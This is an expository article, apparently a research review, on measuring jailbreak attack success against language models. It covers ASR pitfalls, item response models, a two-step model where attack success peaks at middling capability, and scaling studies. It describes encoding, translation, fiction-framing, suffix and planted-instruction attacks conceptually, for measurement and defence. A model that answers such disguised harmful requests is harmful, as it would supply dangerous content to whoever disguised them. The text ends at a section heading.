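# Jailbreak success as a function of model capability and attack difficulty

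## What a jailbreak success rate measures and how item response models divide it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Attackers may argue for the request, put it inside a story, translate it into a language that is scarce in the training data, or encode it. Researchers usually summarise how well an attack works with one percentage, the attack success rate. Greater model capability could lower or raise this rate. A more capable model may recognise a disguised request that a weaker one misses. But it may also be able to read a disguise that the weaker one cannot, in which case only the more capable model could give a harmful answer.

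An exam mark has a similar weakness, since it depends on both the candidate and the questions. Psychologists address this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties from a table of responses. AI researchers have begun to fit IRT models to data on how language models respond to attacks. The factors they can hope to separate depend on what goes into a success rate.

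*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a jailbreak test. The target is the model under attack together with its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its replies are. The attacker turns a plain harmful request into a new prompt. A judge, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, compares the target's reply with the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test set that draw a harmful answer under a given attack, number of tries and judge. ASR counts requests rather than individual tries, so if the rules allow fifty tries and one gets through, the request counts as a success.

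Suppose developers have trained three models never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel. A tester asks each model, in Latin, for the culprit in 100 novels, and each gives the right name for ten. The first model reads Latin well and declines the other 90 requests. The second knows almost no Latin and responds to the other 90 with remarks about Roman history. The third understands every request and declines none, but names the wrong culprit 90 times. All three have a jailbreak success rate of 10%. Better Latin would not change the first model's rate, but it could raise the second's to 100%.

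The same confusion occurs in real tests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into four languages with little training data and gave them to three small models. A judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases, and counted any reply without one as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that scored the replies for refusal, specificity and convincingness counted four (2.7%). The researchers read 50 replies from one of the target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a harmful answer. Nobody has checked the stricter judge against human labels in this setting, so 2.7% may be too low.

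The phrase "attack difficulty" can mean either attack strength, which is how hard an attack is for a model to withstand, or reading difficulty, which is how much skill a model needs to understand the disguised request. A persuasive appeal in plain English may be strong and very easy to read. A request in an obscure encoding is hard to read, and its strength matters only for models that can read it.

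### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing jailbreak success rates fairly. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a drug trial, in which no one would call a treatment better because more patients survived two years with it than survived three years without it.

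Jailbreak studies have compared attack success rates (ASRs) based on different numbers of tries. One study reported an ASR of 0.89 for an attack that varies the target's sampling settings and 0.31 for an attack that adds an optimised suffix to the request. The sampling attack drew 392 replies per request (eight under each of 49 settings) and counted a success if the judge passed the one that a scoring model ranked highest. The suffix attack drew one reply per request. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 0.98, so an attack that rarely works on a single try can still have a high ASR.

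Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an early open model with a reputation for refusing, without any attack. They gave it 160 unaltered requests and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. In an earlier comparison on the same model, most of the elaborate jailbreaks scored below 60% with about as many tries, though under a different judge.

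The number of tries can also reverse the order of two attacks. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that sets the request in a fictional scenario. They then limited each attack to five replies per request, which meant cutting the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. Under that limit, the rewriting attack had a success rate of 16% and the fictional scenario 66%. Success rates also depend on an attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one encoding attack in 36 settings on Llama-3.1-8B. The best single setting succeeded on 17.0% of requests, while at least one setting succeeded on 43.0%.

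Judges introduce an error that more data will not remove. Write α for the true success rate. A judge that catches a share TPR of the real successes, and mistakes a share FPR of the failures for successes, will report on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46. On the first system the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, and on the second it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. For the ASRs to be comparable, the judge must have the same error rates for successes and for failures on both systems, not just the same overall accuracy. If weaker models produce more garbled text under attack, and a judge tends to mistake garbled text for compliance, the judge's errors alone can make more capable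 models look safer.

The requests also need checking. One widely used set of "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the set's ten prompts on political activities, one clearly broke the policy it was supposed to test, seven were borderline, and two plainly did not break it. Two ASRs are comparable when they come from the same goals and prompts, the same number of tries, and a judge that errs in the same way for both.

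### The item response model

Even a perfectly matched attack success rate (ASR) averages requests of very unequal difficulty. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which covers four multimodal models in English and Mexican Spanish, the prompt accounted for more of the variation in outcomes than the model did. Item response theory (IRT) gives each prompt its own difficulty.

The starting point is what the Stanford AIMS Lab, in its online textbook on AI measurement, calls the response matrix: a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. An item here is one harmful prompt in one attacked form. The entry is 1 if the model responded safely and 0 if it did not. The simplest model of such a table, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

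P(safe) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's position on the scale is θ, which psychologists call ability, and the item's position is b, its difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a safe response is 50%. It rises to 73% when θ is one unit above b, and to 88% when θ is two units above. For a fixed item, plotting this probability against θ gives an S-shaped line called the item characteristic curve. In the one-parameter model, all items have curves of the same shape, shifted left or right.

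Some items separate models more sharply than others, and the two-parameter model allows for this with a discrimination a:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)).

The parameter *a* sets how steep the curve is at its midpoint (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*). If *a* is 0.5, a model half a unit below an item's difficulty responds safely 44% of the time and a model half a unit above it does so 56% of the time, so the item does little to distinguish them. If *a* is 2, the figures are 27% and 73%.

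The table illustrates the one-parameter model with invented numbers. Each entry is the probability of a safe response, so the expected ASR with one try is 100% minus that entry. All the attacks are in plain English, so reading difficulty does not affect the probabilities.

| | Weak attack (b = −1) | Middling attack (b = 0) | Strong attack (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = −1) | 50% | 27% | 5% |
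| Model B (θ = 0) | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Model C (θ = 1) | 88% | 73% | 27% |

Suppose one team tests model A with the weak attack and reports an ASR of 50%, while another tests model C with the strong attack and reports 73%. A reader who compares only the ASRs will wrongly conclude that A is safer. An analyst who also knows the strength of each attack can recover θ = −1 for A and θ = 1 for C, and so rank the models correctly.

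Percentages also distort the gap between models. B is ahead of A by 23 points on the weak attack and by 7 on the strong one, but B's odds of a safe response (the chance of a safe response divided by the chance of an unsafe one) are e, or about 2.7, times A's on every attack. *Models*, the chapter on these methods in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, derives the general result that in a one-parameter item response model, the ratio of two models' odds on an item is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which doesn't depend on the item's difficulty.

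The analyst knows neither the models' abilities nor the item parameters and has to estimate both. A standard procedure starts with a rough guess at the abilities, such as each model's count of safe responses. It then finds the item parameters that best fit those guesses, uses them to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The values of θ and b are determined only if the analyst has fixed a zero. Adding 10 to every θ and every b in the table changes no probability, because only differences enter the formula. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, since doubling every θ and b and halving every a changes nothing. Software usually sets the average ability to zero, which is harmless within one study but can mislead when studies are compared. Suppose one laboratory tests last year's models with last year's attacks, and another tests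 this year's models with this year's attacks, with no models or attacks in common. If success rates have fallen, the models may have become more robust or the attacks may have become weaker, and it is impossible to tell which from such data, however much is collected.

Some models or items have to appear on both sides. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses anchor items, whose difficulties are set using a panel of reference models, and places later items on the same scale. The method works poorly for a model outside the panel's range because few anchors lie near its level. A model far more capable than the panel could easily fall outside that range.

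Both formulas make assumptions that attacks can violate. They assume that one number per model governs its responses to every item. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, points out that a model may resist direct harmful requests and still follow instructions hidden in its input. The formulas also assume local independence, meaning that once θ and the item parameters are fixed, the outcome on one item carries no further information about the outcome on another. A test set that repeats one harmful request under five attacks can violate this assumption, because a model that knows nothing about the topic will give no useful answer to any of the five.

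Item response models also assume monotonicity, meaning that a higher trait level never makes a safe response less likely. An encoded attack added to the table could violate this assumption if model A cannot decode it. A might respond "safely" 95% of the time, while B and C, which can decode it, do so 50% and 73% of the time. No choice of a and b fits these rates, because a logistic curve only rises or only falls. If A is also the least capable of the three, success on this attack peaks at middling capability.

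When every model faces the same items, IRT ranks the models almost the same way as their raw scores do. The one-parameter model gives exactly the same ranking as a count of safe responses. With the two-parameter model, Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between θ and the raw safety score on every benchmark. IRT is more useful when different models have faced different items, and when many scores are close to the maximum. On one set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and their θ estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can be almost five units apart on that scale. This reflects a real difference, 43 unsafe responses against one, but the θ estimates for the best models depend on only a handful of responses.

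### Why θ is not capability

In an ordinary exam, the "ability" θ is skill, but when an analyst fits the formula to safe and unsafe responses, θ measures robustness, the tendency to respond safely under attack. A more skilled model is not necessarily more robust. One of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed asks multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons and counts a correct answer as unsafe, so models that know less biology get a higher "latent safety ability" on that test.

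A model that refuses everything also gets a high θ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a later chapter of the same textbook, therefore recommends mixing in harmless requests, so that needless refusals count as errors. The chapter also gives each model two traits, standard ability and adversarial robustness, and lets the probability of a correct or safe response depend on a weighted sum of the two. The correlation between the traits can then be estimated from data. A weighted sum is less suitable for disguised requests because it lets a surplus of one trait make up for a lack of the other, and willingness to answer cannot make up for being unable to decode the request.

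A study of how robustness changes with capability therefore has to measure capability separately, using tests that contain no attack, such as MMLU-Pro, a broad examination of knowledge and reasoning. Otherwise it has only one variable. Interpreting difficulty also requires independent evidence. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics that rate tasks on 18 kinds of demand, including skills and knowledge, and rates models on the same scales. A model at level 2 on some skill will probably fail a task that requires level 4, however well it does on the other scales. Unlike IRT estimates, these ratings do not depend on which other models are in the sample.

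There is also reason to expect that a more skilled model will not always be more robust. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why safety training fails. In the first, competing objectives, an attack sets the model's capabilities against its safety goals, for example by making refusal look unhelpful. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model's capabilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. For example, a model may learn to read an encoding or a minor language from its vast pretraining text, while the much smaller set of examples that taught it to refuse was mostly in plain English. It then understands a harmful request in that encoding or language but does not refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same imbalance in training data and also hypothesises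 that attacks a model withstands individually can succeed in combination.

Wei and colleagues designed new attacks from their two ideas and tested them on models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests from the models' own red-teaming sets. Those models are long out of date, and a result on a few systems of one generation cannot establish a trend. The researchers nevertheless argued from it that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that scaling alone will not make them so. On this view, a model is most exposed when it has just become able to understand a kind of disguised request that its safety training never included. After that, its exposure depends on whether its refusals start to carry over to unfamiliar inputs or its developers extend the training to cover them.

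## Why attack success can rise and then fall as models improve

An encoded harmful request draws a harmful answer only if the target first understands it and then fails to refuse it. Suppose that understanding becomes more likely as capability rises, and failure to refuse less likely. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a formula for the success rate S of one attack, tried once, on a target of capability c:

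S(c) = σ(a(c − d)) · σ(−k(c − s)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the item response formulas. The first factor is the probability that the target understands the request. It rises with c, reaching 50% when c equals the reading difficulty d, and the parameter a sets its steepness. The second factor is the probability that the target answers a request it has understood. It falls with c, reaching 50% when c equals s, and the parameter k sets its steepness. A stronger attack has a higher s because only more capable models withstand it.

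The formula is an illustration and was not fitted to data. Understanding and refusal may not follow logistic curves in real models. The value of s depends on the model as well as the attack, since developers can lower it by training a model to refuse that kind of request. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a value of k estimated across released models would mix the effects of capability and safety training.

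### Where the peak lies

The logarithm of S has its peak in the same place as S and is easier to differentiate:

slope of ln S = a(1 − P(understand)) − k · P(refuse if understood).

The slope of attack success against capability is zero where a(1 − P(understand)) = k · P(refuse if understood). The left side is the proportional gain from better understanding, which shrinks from a towards zero as capability rises. The right side is the proportional loss from better refusal, which grows from zero towards k. If a and k are both positive, the two sides are equal at exactly one capability level, and success rises up to that level and falls after it.

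When a = k, the peak is at (d + s)/2 and its height is σ(a(s − d)/2)². The table uses a = k = 1, d = 0 and s = 4.

| Capability c | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the request | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Answers if it understands | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Attack succeeds | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The linear correlation between capability and success across these five models is zero, even though capability is the only thing that differs between them. A team with accurate measurements would report that more capable models are easier to attack if it tested only the first three, and the opposite if it tested only the last three.

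The height of the peak depends on how much more capable a model must be to refuse an encoding reliably than to read it. If s is 8 instead of 4, success peaks at 0.96. If s equals d, so that reading and reliable refusal start at about the same capability, the peak is only 0.25. If s is −4, the peak is below 0.02, and few experiments would detect it.

Some attacks have no visible peak. For a persuasive request in plain English, d is far below the capability of any current chat model, so the first factor is close to 1 and success only falls as capability increases. If refusal does not depend on capability (k = 0), success only rises, leveling off at σ(0) = 0.5.

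One side of the peak can be steeper than the other. With a = 2 and k = 0.5, and d and s as before, success peaks at 0.74 near c = 1.4. Success is 0.11 when c is 2.4 units below the peak, but it doesn't fall back to 0.11 until c is more than six units above the peak. An attack like this would become effective within a generation or two of models and then slowly lose its effect.

### Fitting a standard item response model to a peak

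Suppose an analyst tests the five models in the table on equal numbers of requests, knows the capability of each, and fits the two-parameter model to the safe responses. The safe rates are 0.88, 0.51, 0.22, 0.51 and 0.88. The best-fitting discrimination is zero, so the fitted curve is a flat line at 0.60, which is 38 percentage points too high for the middle model and 28 too low for the weakest and strongest. The discrimination would be negative if the analyst used only the three weakest models, and positive with only the three strongest.

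In most studies, the analyst does not know the models' capability and estimates θ from the attack results. If the success rate of every attack in the test peaks at about the same capability, the models at c = −2 and c = 6 will give safe responses equally often and receive the same θ, even though the first cannot read the requests and the second refuses them.

If the attacks peak at different capabilities, they shift θ in different directions. For example, a second, more obscure encoding with d = 4 and s = 8 peaks at c = 6. As c rises from 2 to 6, success on the first attack falls from 0.78 to 0.12, while success on the second rises from 0.12 to 0.78. Luo described this pattern in a 2002 note on attitude surveys, where items with single-peaked curves correlate positively with nearby items and negatively with distant ones. An attack whose results correlate negatively with those of most others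 in the test will get a negative discrimination.

The same problem arises when political scientists analyse voting records. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) analysed 846 votes by 438 members of the US House of Representatives in the 116th Congress. Some of the most left-wing Democrats had voted with Republicans against their own party's bills, which they thought too timid and the Republicans thought too liberal. A two-parameter model placed the left-wing group known as the Squad among the moderates, while a model that allowed for single-peaked curves placed its members at the liberal end of the House. Both models fitted the votes very well overall, so a good overall fit does not guarantee that a model places the extremes correctly.

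Data cleaning can also remove the evidence for a peak. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks by finding questions on which stronger models were marked wrong more often than weaker ones. They point out that a two-parameter fit hides such failures in the difficulty or the discrimination, so they added a parameter for the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. Of the 200 questions with the clearest signal, 95% had a wrong key, according to a consensus of strong language models. To set the ability scale, they first left out questions whose results did not rise with overall accuracy and allowed only positive discriminations.

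Those are sensible choices for questions with a correct answer. But a jailbreak may work better on more capable models simply because weaker models can't read it. An analyst who discarded that attack as faulty would discard the rising side of the curve.

### Models that multiply the steps

Several kinds of item response model from psychology can produce a peak. In those closest to the two-step formula, each test-taker has more than one trait and the probabilities for each trait are multiplied, so success is likely only if every trait is high. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) compares these non-compensatory models with compensatory ones, which add the traits before converting the total into a probability, so one high trait can make up for a low one.

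Suppose a target's reading skill is four units below what an encoding requires, and its willingness to answer is four units above what the request requires. In the simplest compensatory model, the two differences cancel and the attack succeeds half the time. In the non-compensatory model, the probability of success is σ(−4) · σ(4), or 1.8%. The second figure is more plausible when the target can hardly read the request.

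The choice between a compensatory and a non-compensatory model also determines whether a peak is possible. If reading skill rises linearly with capability and willingness falls linearly, any weighted sum of the two is also linear, so the compensatory curve can only rise, only fall or stay flat. A product of the two probabilities can rise and then fall, even though each probability moves in only one direction. The two-step formula is the special case of the non-compensatory model in which capability determines both traits. The full model estimates the traits separately, so it can represent two equally capable language models that differ in how reliably they refuse.

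Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms on language-model data in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave 1,040 planning problems to 11 open models from three families and varied how much the models could reason. On results held out from fitting, the average error score was 0.357 for the statistical model with one trait, 0.353 for the one with two traits that add, and 0.325 for the one with two that multiply. One of the two traits improved with model size and the other hardly did.

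Huang and colleagues also report two criteria that penalise extra parameters, AIC and BIC, and both favour two traits that multiply over a single trait. The BIC result is fragile because its penalty grows with the sample size. The reported values correspond to a sample of nine, and with ten or more, BIC would favour a single trait for the same fits. The predictions on held-out results are better evidence, though they concern planning problems, not attacks.

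### Models for tasks with stages

In 1980, Susan Embretson, then publishing as Susan Whitely, developed a multiplicative model for tasks that people solve in stages. *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks* (Embretson and Yang, 2006) explains why adding traits is wrong for such tasks. A later stage needs the correct output of an earlier one, so skill at the later stage cannot make up for failure at the earlier one. In the multicomponent model, each stage has its own trait, difficulty and one-parameter formula for the probability of success. The probability of solving the task is the product of the stage probabilities.

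The researcher chooses the stages in advance from a theory of the task and, where possible, tests them separately. In Whitely's study of verbal analogies, people first solved complete items and later did two partial tasks built from the same items. In one, they saw the analogy without the answer options and stated the rule behind it. In the other, they received the correct rule and picked the answer. Two further parameters give the chance of solving the full item after passing every stage and after failing at least one. In a jailbreak test, the second parameter could account for garbled replies that a judge mistakes for harmful answers.

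Testing the stages separately makes the estimates more accurate. Embretson and Yang simulated 2,000 people answering 15 items with two stages each. Their estimates of each trait correlated with the true values at 0.93 when they used the partial tasks and the full items together, and at about 0.82 when they used the full items alone. Jailbreak studies have far fewer than 2,000 models, so their estimates would probably be even less accurate without a separate test.

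Researchers can easily test the first stage, decoding, on its own by encoding something harmless and asking the target to recover it. The second stage, whether the target refuses a request it has decoded, is harder to isolate. Giving the target the decoded text would turn it into a plain request, the kind that safety training covers best. A target might refuse the plain version every time and still answer the encoded one. Researchers therefore have to infer the refusal rate for understood encoded requests from the attack results.

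When a test set mixes encoded requests with persuasion in plain English, only some of the items have a decoding stage. *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* extends Embretson's model to tests whose stages differ from item to item.

### Unfolding models

Psychologists who measure attitudes have long worked with single-peaked curves. For example, people with mixed feelings about capital punishment agree that it is necessary but regrettable, while firm opponents and firm supporters both disagree, for opposite reasons. Clyde Coombs, who studied such data from the 1950s, called recovering people's positions from their answers "unfolding", because two opposite positions are folded into the same answer.

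In *A hyperbolic cosine latent trait model for unfolding dichotomous single-stimulus responses* (1993), Andrich and Luo started from an ordinary model with three ordered categories, which were disagreeing from below, agreeing, and disagreeing from above. The curve for agreeing has a single peak. Since the data do not show which kind of disagreement a person meant, they added the probabilities of the two. A safe response to an encoded attack is similarly ambiguous, because the target may have been too weak to read the request or strong enough to refuse it.

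In the version that Luo later gave, the probability of agreement is

P(agree) = cosh ρ / (cosh ρ + cosh(θ − δ)),

where cosh x is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, δ is the position of the peak, and ρ is the distance from the peak to the points where agreement is at 50%. When a = k, the two-step formula is exactly this curve multiplied by a constant:

S(c) = σ(a(s − d)) · cosh ρ / (cosh ρ + cosh(a(c − m))), with m = (d + s)/2 and ρ = a(s − d)/2.

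For the attack in the table, the constant is 0.98, so an unfolding model would fit it almost perfectly. The fit is worse for attacks that rarely succeed, because the hyperbolic cosine curve has to reach 50% somewhere, while the two-step curve peaks at 25% when s = d.

*The Generalized Graded Unfolding Model* (Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin, 1998) extended the approach to answers with several grades and let the thresholds between grades vary from item to item. That would suit a judge that scores replies on a scale from refusal to full compliance. The model needs only one more parameter per item than a standard model. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, who applied it to Congress, also simulated votes with no peaks. Its estimates of people's positions correlated at 0.999 with the standard model's, because it placed every peak outside the range of the sample. An analyst who tries it on attacks that turn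 out to have no peak therefore loses little apart from computing time.

It still has two limitations for jailbreak data. Its curves are symmetric, but the two-step curve is symmetric only when a = k, and *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) argues that symmetry is unlikely to hold in practice. It also has only one trait, so it cannot represent a highly capable model that seldom refuses.

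Finally, Andrich stresses in *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences* (1995) that two positions on the scale give the same probability of agreement. The direction of the scale is also arbitrary, since its mirror image fits equally well. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery settled the direction in an analysis of Senate votes by requiring Ted Kennedy, a well-known liberal, to be on the left. A jailbreak researcher could do the same with a model known to be weak.

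### Predicting difficulty from features

The models so far estimate each item's difficulty from the responses to it. Explanatory item response models instead predict difficulty from features of the item. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces them from Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 to a general framework that De Boeck and Wilson published in 2004. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) gives Fischer's equation with an error term:

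difficulty of item j = Σ (amount of feature n in item j) × (effect of feature n) + error.

The error term allows two items with the same features to differ in difficulty, and it can be large. In one reading test for teachers, features such as complex syntax and the knowledge required left about 35% of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

Predicting difficulty better will not by itself produce a peak, because Fischer's model still has one trait and a curve that only rises. In 1984, Embretson combined Fischer's model with her multicomponent model, so that features predict the difficulty of each stage separately. In a test of paragraph comprehension, vocabulary and syntax determine how hard the text is to take in, while the amount of inference determines how hard it is to choose the answer. For an encoded attack, the rarity of the encoding and the number of decoding steps might predict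 d, and the kind of harm requested and the framing of the request might predict s.

The length of the request probably belongs among the features for d. Zhou and colleagues include a scale for task volume because a task with many simple parts offers more chances for error even if no part is hard. The same is true of a long encoded message. If a target model reads each word correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read 20 words without error 82% of the time but 100 words only 37% of the time. Across 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues found that ratings of this kind predicted success on individual tasks better than the alternatives they tried, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. Similar ratings for attacks could help researchers predict the capability level at which attack success peaks for an encoding they have not yet tested.

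### Data that would separate the steps

None of these models can separate the two steps using attack results alone if there is too little data. A success rate of 0.12 in the table could belong to the model at c = −2 or the one at c = 6. A decoding test with harmless messages can distinguish them, because the first would decode 12% of the messages and the second more than 99%. Dividing the success rate by the decoding rate estimates how often each model answers the messages it decodes, which is practically always for the first and 12% of the time for the second. This estimate assumes that a model decodes harmful and harmless messages equally well, and that its failures on the harmless test are not refusals.

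The estimate is much less precise for weak models. With 100 requests in each test, its standard error would be about 0.03 for the model at c = 6 and 0.38 for the model at c = −2, which understands only about a dozen of the requests. Tests on weak models therefore provide much more information about d than about s.

For the same reason, a study needs models on both sides of the peak. If s were 6 instead of 4, success at c = −2 would still be 0.12, and at c = 0 it would be 0.50 instead of 0.49. At c = 2 the difference would be nine points, which a moderately large test could detect. At c = 6 success would be 0.50 instead of 0.12. Until models that capable exist, researchers can fit the rising side of the curve closely and still be badly wrong about where it starts to fall.

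Capability also needs to be measured separately from the attack results, because a scale built from those results may give the least and most capable models the same score and hide the peak. Differences in safety training also make k harder to estimate. Models of several sizes from one family, trained to refuse with the same data and methods, would give a cleaner estimate than a collection of products released over three years.

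### Adding the usefulness of the answer

A target may understand a request and agree to it but still give a wrong or useless answer. If the judge counts only useful answers as successes, the formula needs a third factor, σ(v(c − u)), where u is the capability at which half the answers given are useful and v sets how steeply that share rises. A target that half-understands a request will tend to answer it badly, so usefulness is not independent of understanding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding success and answer accuracy in an audit of three Claude models. The third factor should therefore describe usefulness only among requests the target has fully understood.

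The peak now lies where a(1 − P(understand)) + v(1 − P(useful)) = k · P(refuse if understood). Because of the extra term on the left, success keeps rising until a higher capability. With v = 1, u = 2 and the other values as in the table, the peak moves from c = 2 to about c = 3.1, and its height drops from 0.78 to 0.51. The models at c = −2 and c = 6, which both had success rates of 12%, now give useful harmful answers to 0.2% and 12% of requests, respectively.

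## Inverse scaling and attacks on models of different sizes

If models become easier to jailbreak as they become more capable, they show inverse scaling, which means that results on a task get worse as language models get better at predicting text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such tasks, and report on it in *Inverse Scaling*. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, along with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task would not win because of a quirk found only in GPT-3. The largest models in the contest were trained with about 100,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Crowdworkers checked the answer keys, because a test with wrong answers marked as right would also show inverse scaling.

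The contest drew 99 submissions, and eleven won third prizes. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, largely because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in practice. They proposed four causes for the eleven results:

- Larger models rely more on memorised text. When a prompt asked for a quotation that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy", larger models were more likely to prefer "fonder".
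- Larger models are better at imitating human mistakes. On a logical inference that people often get wrong, accuracy fell from about 100% to about 0%. The right answer was always "Yes", so a bias towards one word could have exaggerated the fall.
- Some tasks contain an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. In one set of questions, larger models overlooked the word "not".
- Correct examples in a prompt can suggest a wrong rule. One prompt gave examples of wise and foolish bets in which every wise bet had also won, and larger models then judged a foolish bet by its lucky outcome.

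The winning task most like an attack told models to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions in them. The last sentence contained an instruction. The smallest models could not even copy the text. Models trained with about 10²¹ operations could, but larger ones did worse as they began to follow the planted instruction. The worst-scoring models came from series trained to follow instructions or to be helpful. The task measured the probability a model gave to the right text, so some of the decline may come from growing confidence in wrong answers.

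### Curves that turned upward

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same eleven tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks and improved throughout on one. The other four tasks, including the one with planted instructions, still showed inverse scaling. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the curves for three of those four tasks U-shaped and the fourth flat.

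The recovery was often partial. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the tasks counted as U-shaped, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. On the quotation task, scores rose only slightly, at the largest of just four PaLM sizes. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on the logical inference task but did worse on the quotation task than every GPT-3 model. A trend across small models did not reliably predict even whether larger ones would do better or worse.

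Both groups suggest that a distracting task could produce a U-shape. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask what a beagle is not. The smallest models cannot handle the format, so they guess. Larger ones know that a beagle is a dog and choose "dog", so they score below chance. A model that also understands the negation answers correctly. Wei, Kim and colleagues call this explanation speculative. They add that testing the distracting task separately would not settle whether it is correct, because the distracting task and the intended task may interact.

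Disguised harmful requests are loosely analogous. Decoding and answering the request corresponds to the distracting task, and recognising it as harmful corresponds to the true one. A U-shaped curve for safety would then match the peak in attack success in the two-step model. However, a model that guesses between two options is right half the time, whereas a model that cannot read a request almost never gives a harmful answer, so the weakest models look almost perfectly safe. More importantly, predicting text can teach a model what "not" means but does little to teach it to refuse, so recovery from a jailbreak peak may depend on safety training.

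### Attacks on classifiers of many sizes

The most systematic evidence on size comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten sizes of Pythia, an open research family, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained the models as classifiers on 20,000 examples of a two-way choice. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two assistant replies, picking the more harmless, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer.

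Every attack added a short string to the text. One used random strings, another used the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, and a third searched for an effective string without gradients. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify an example that the model had classified correctly without the string. This criterion keeps a model's ordinary errors from being mistaken for a lack of robustness. The original text remained in plain English, so the models did not have to decode it.

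Larger models without safety training were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no apparent difference to Pythia's robustness. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

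Howe and colleagues also ran the gradient attack with harmful requests on safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5. Among these models, robustness rose steadily with size. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 56% of the requests and the largest refused 98%. The attack results cover only requests that each model initially refused, so they understate how often the smallest model gave harmful answers overall.

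Howe and colleagues attribute the steadier trend to safety training, and their experiments with adversarial training support this. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but needed more computation overall, because each round required more. Models that were more robust at the start remained so, but the gap did not widen.

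Size also affected how well this training carried over to a changed attack. After training on strings at the end of the text, large Pythia models resisted strings placed 90% of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Larger models may likewise be better at applying refusals learned on plain requests to disguised ones in jailbreaks, but the result for strings at the beginning suggests that this advantage has limits.

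### Attack success and computing effort
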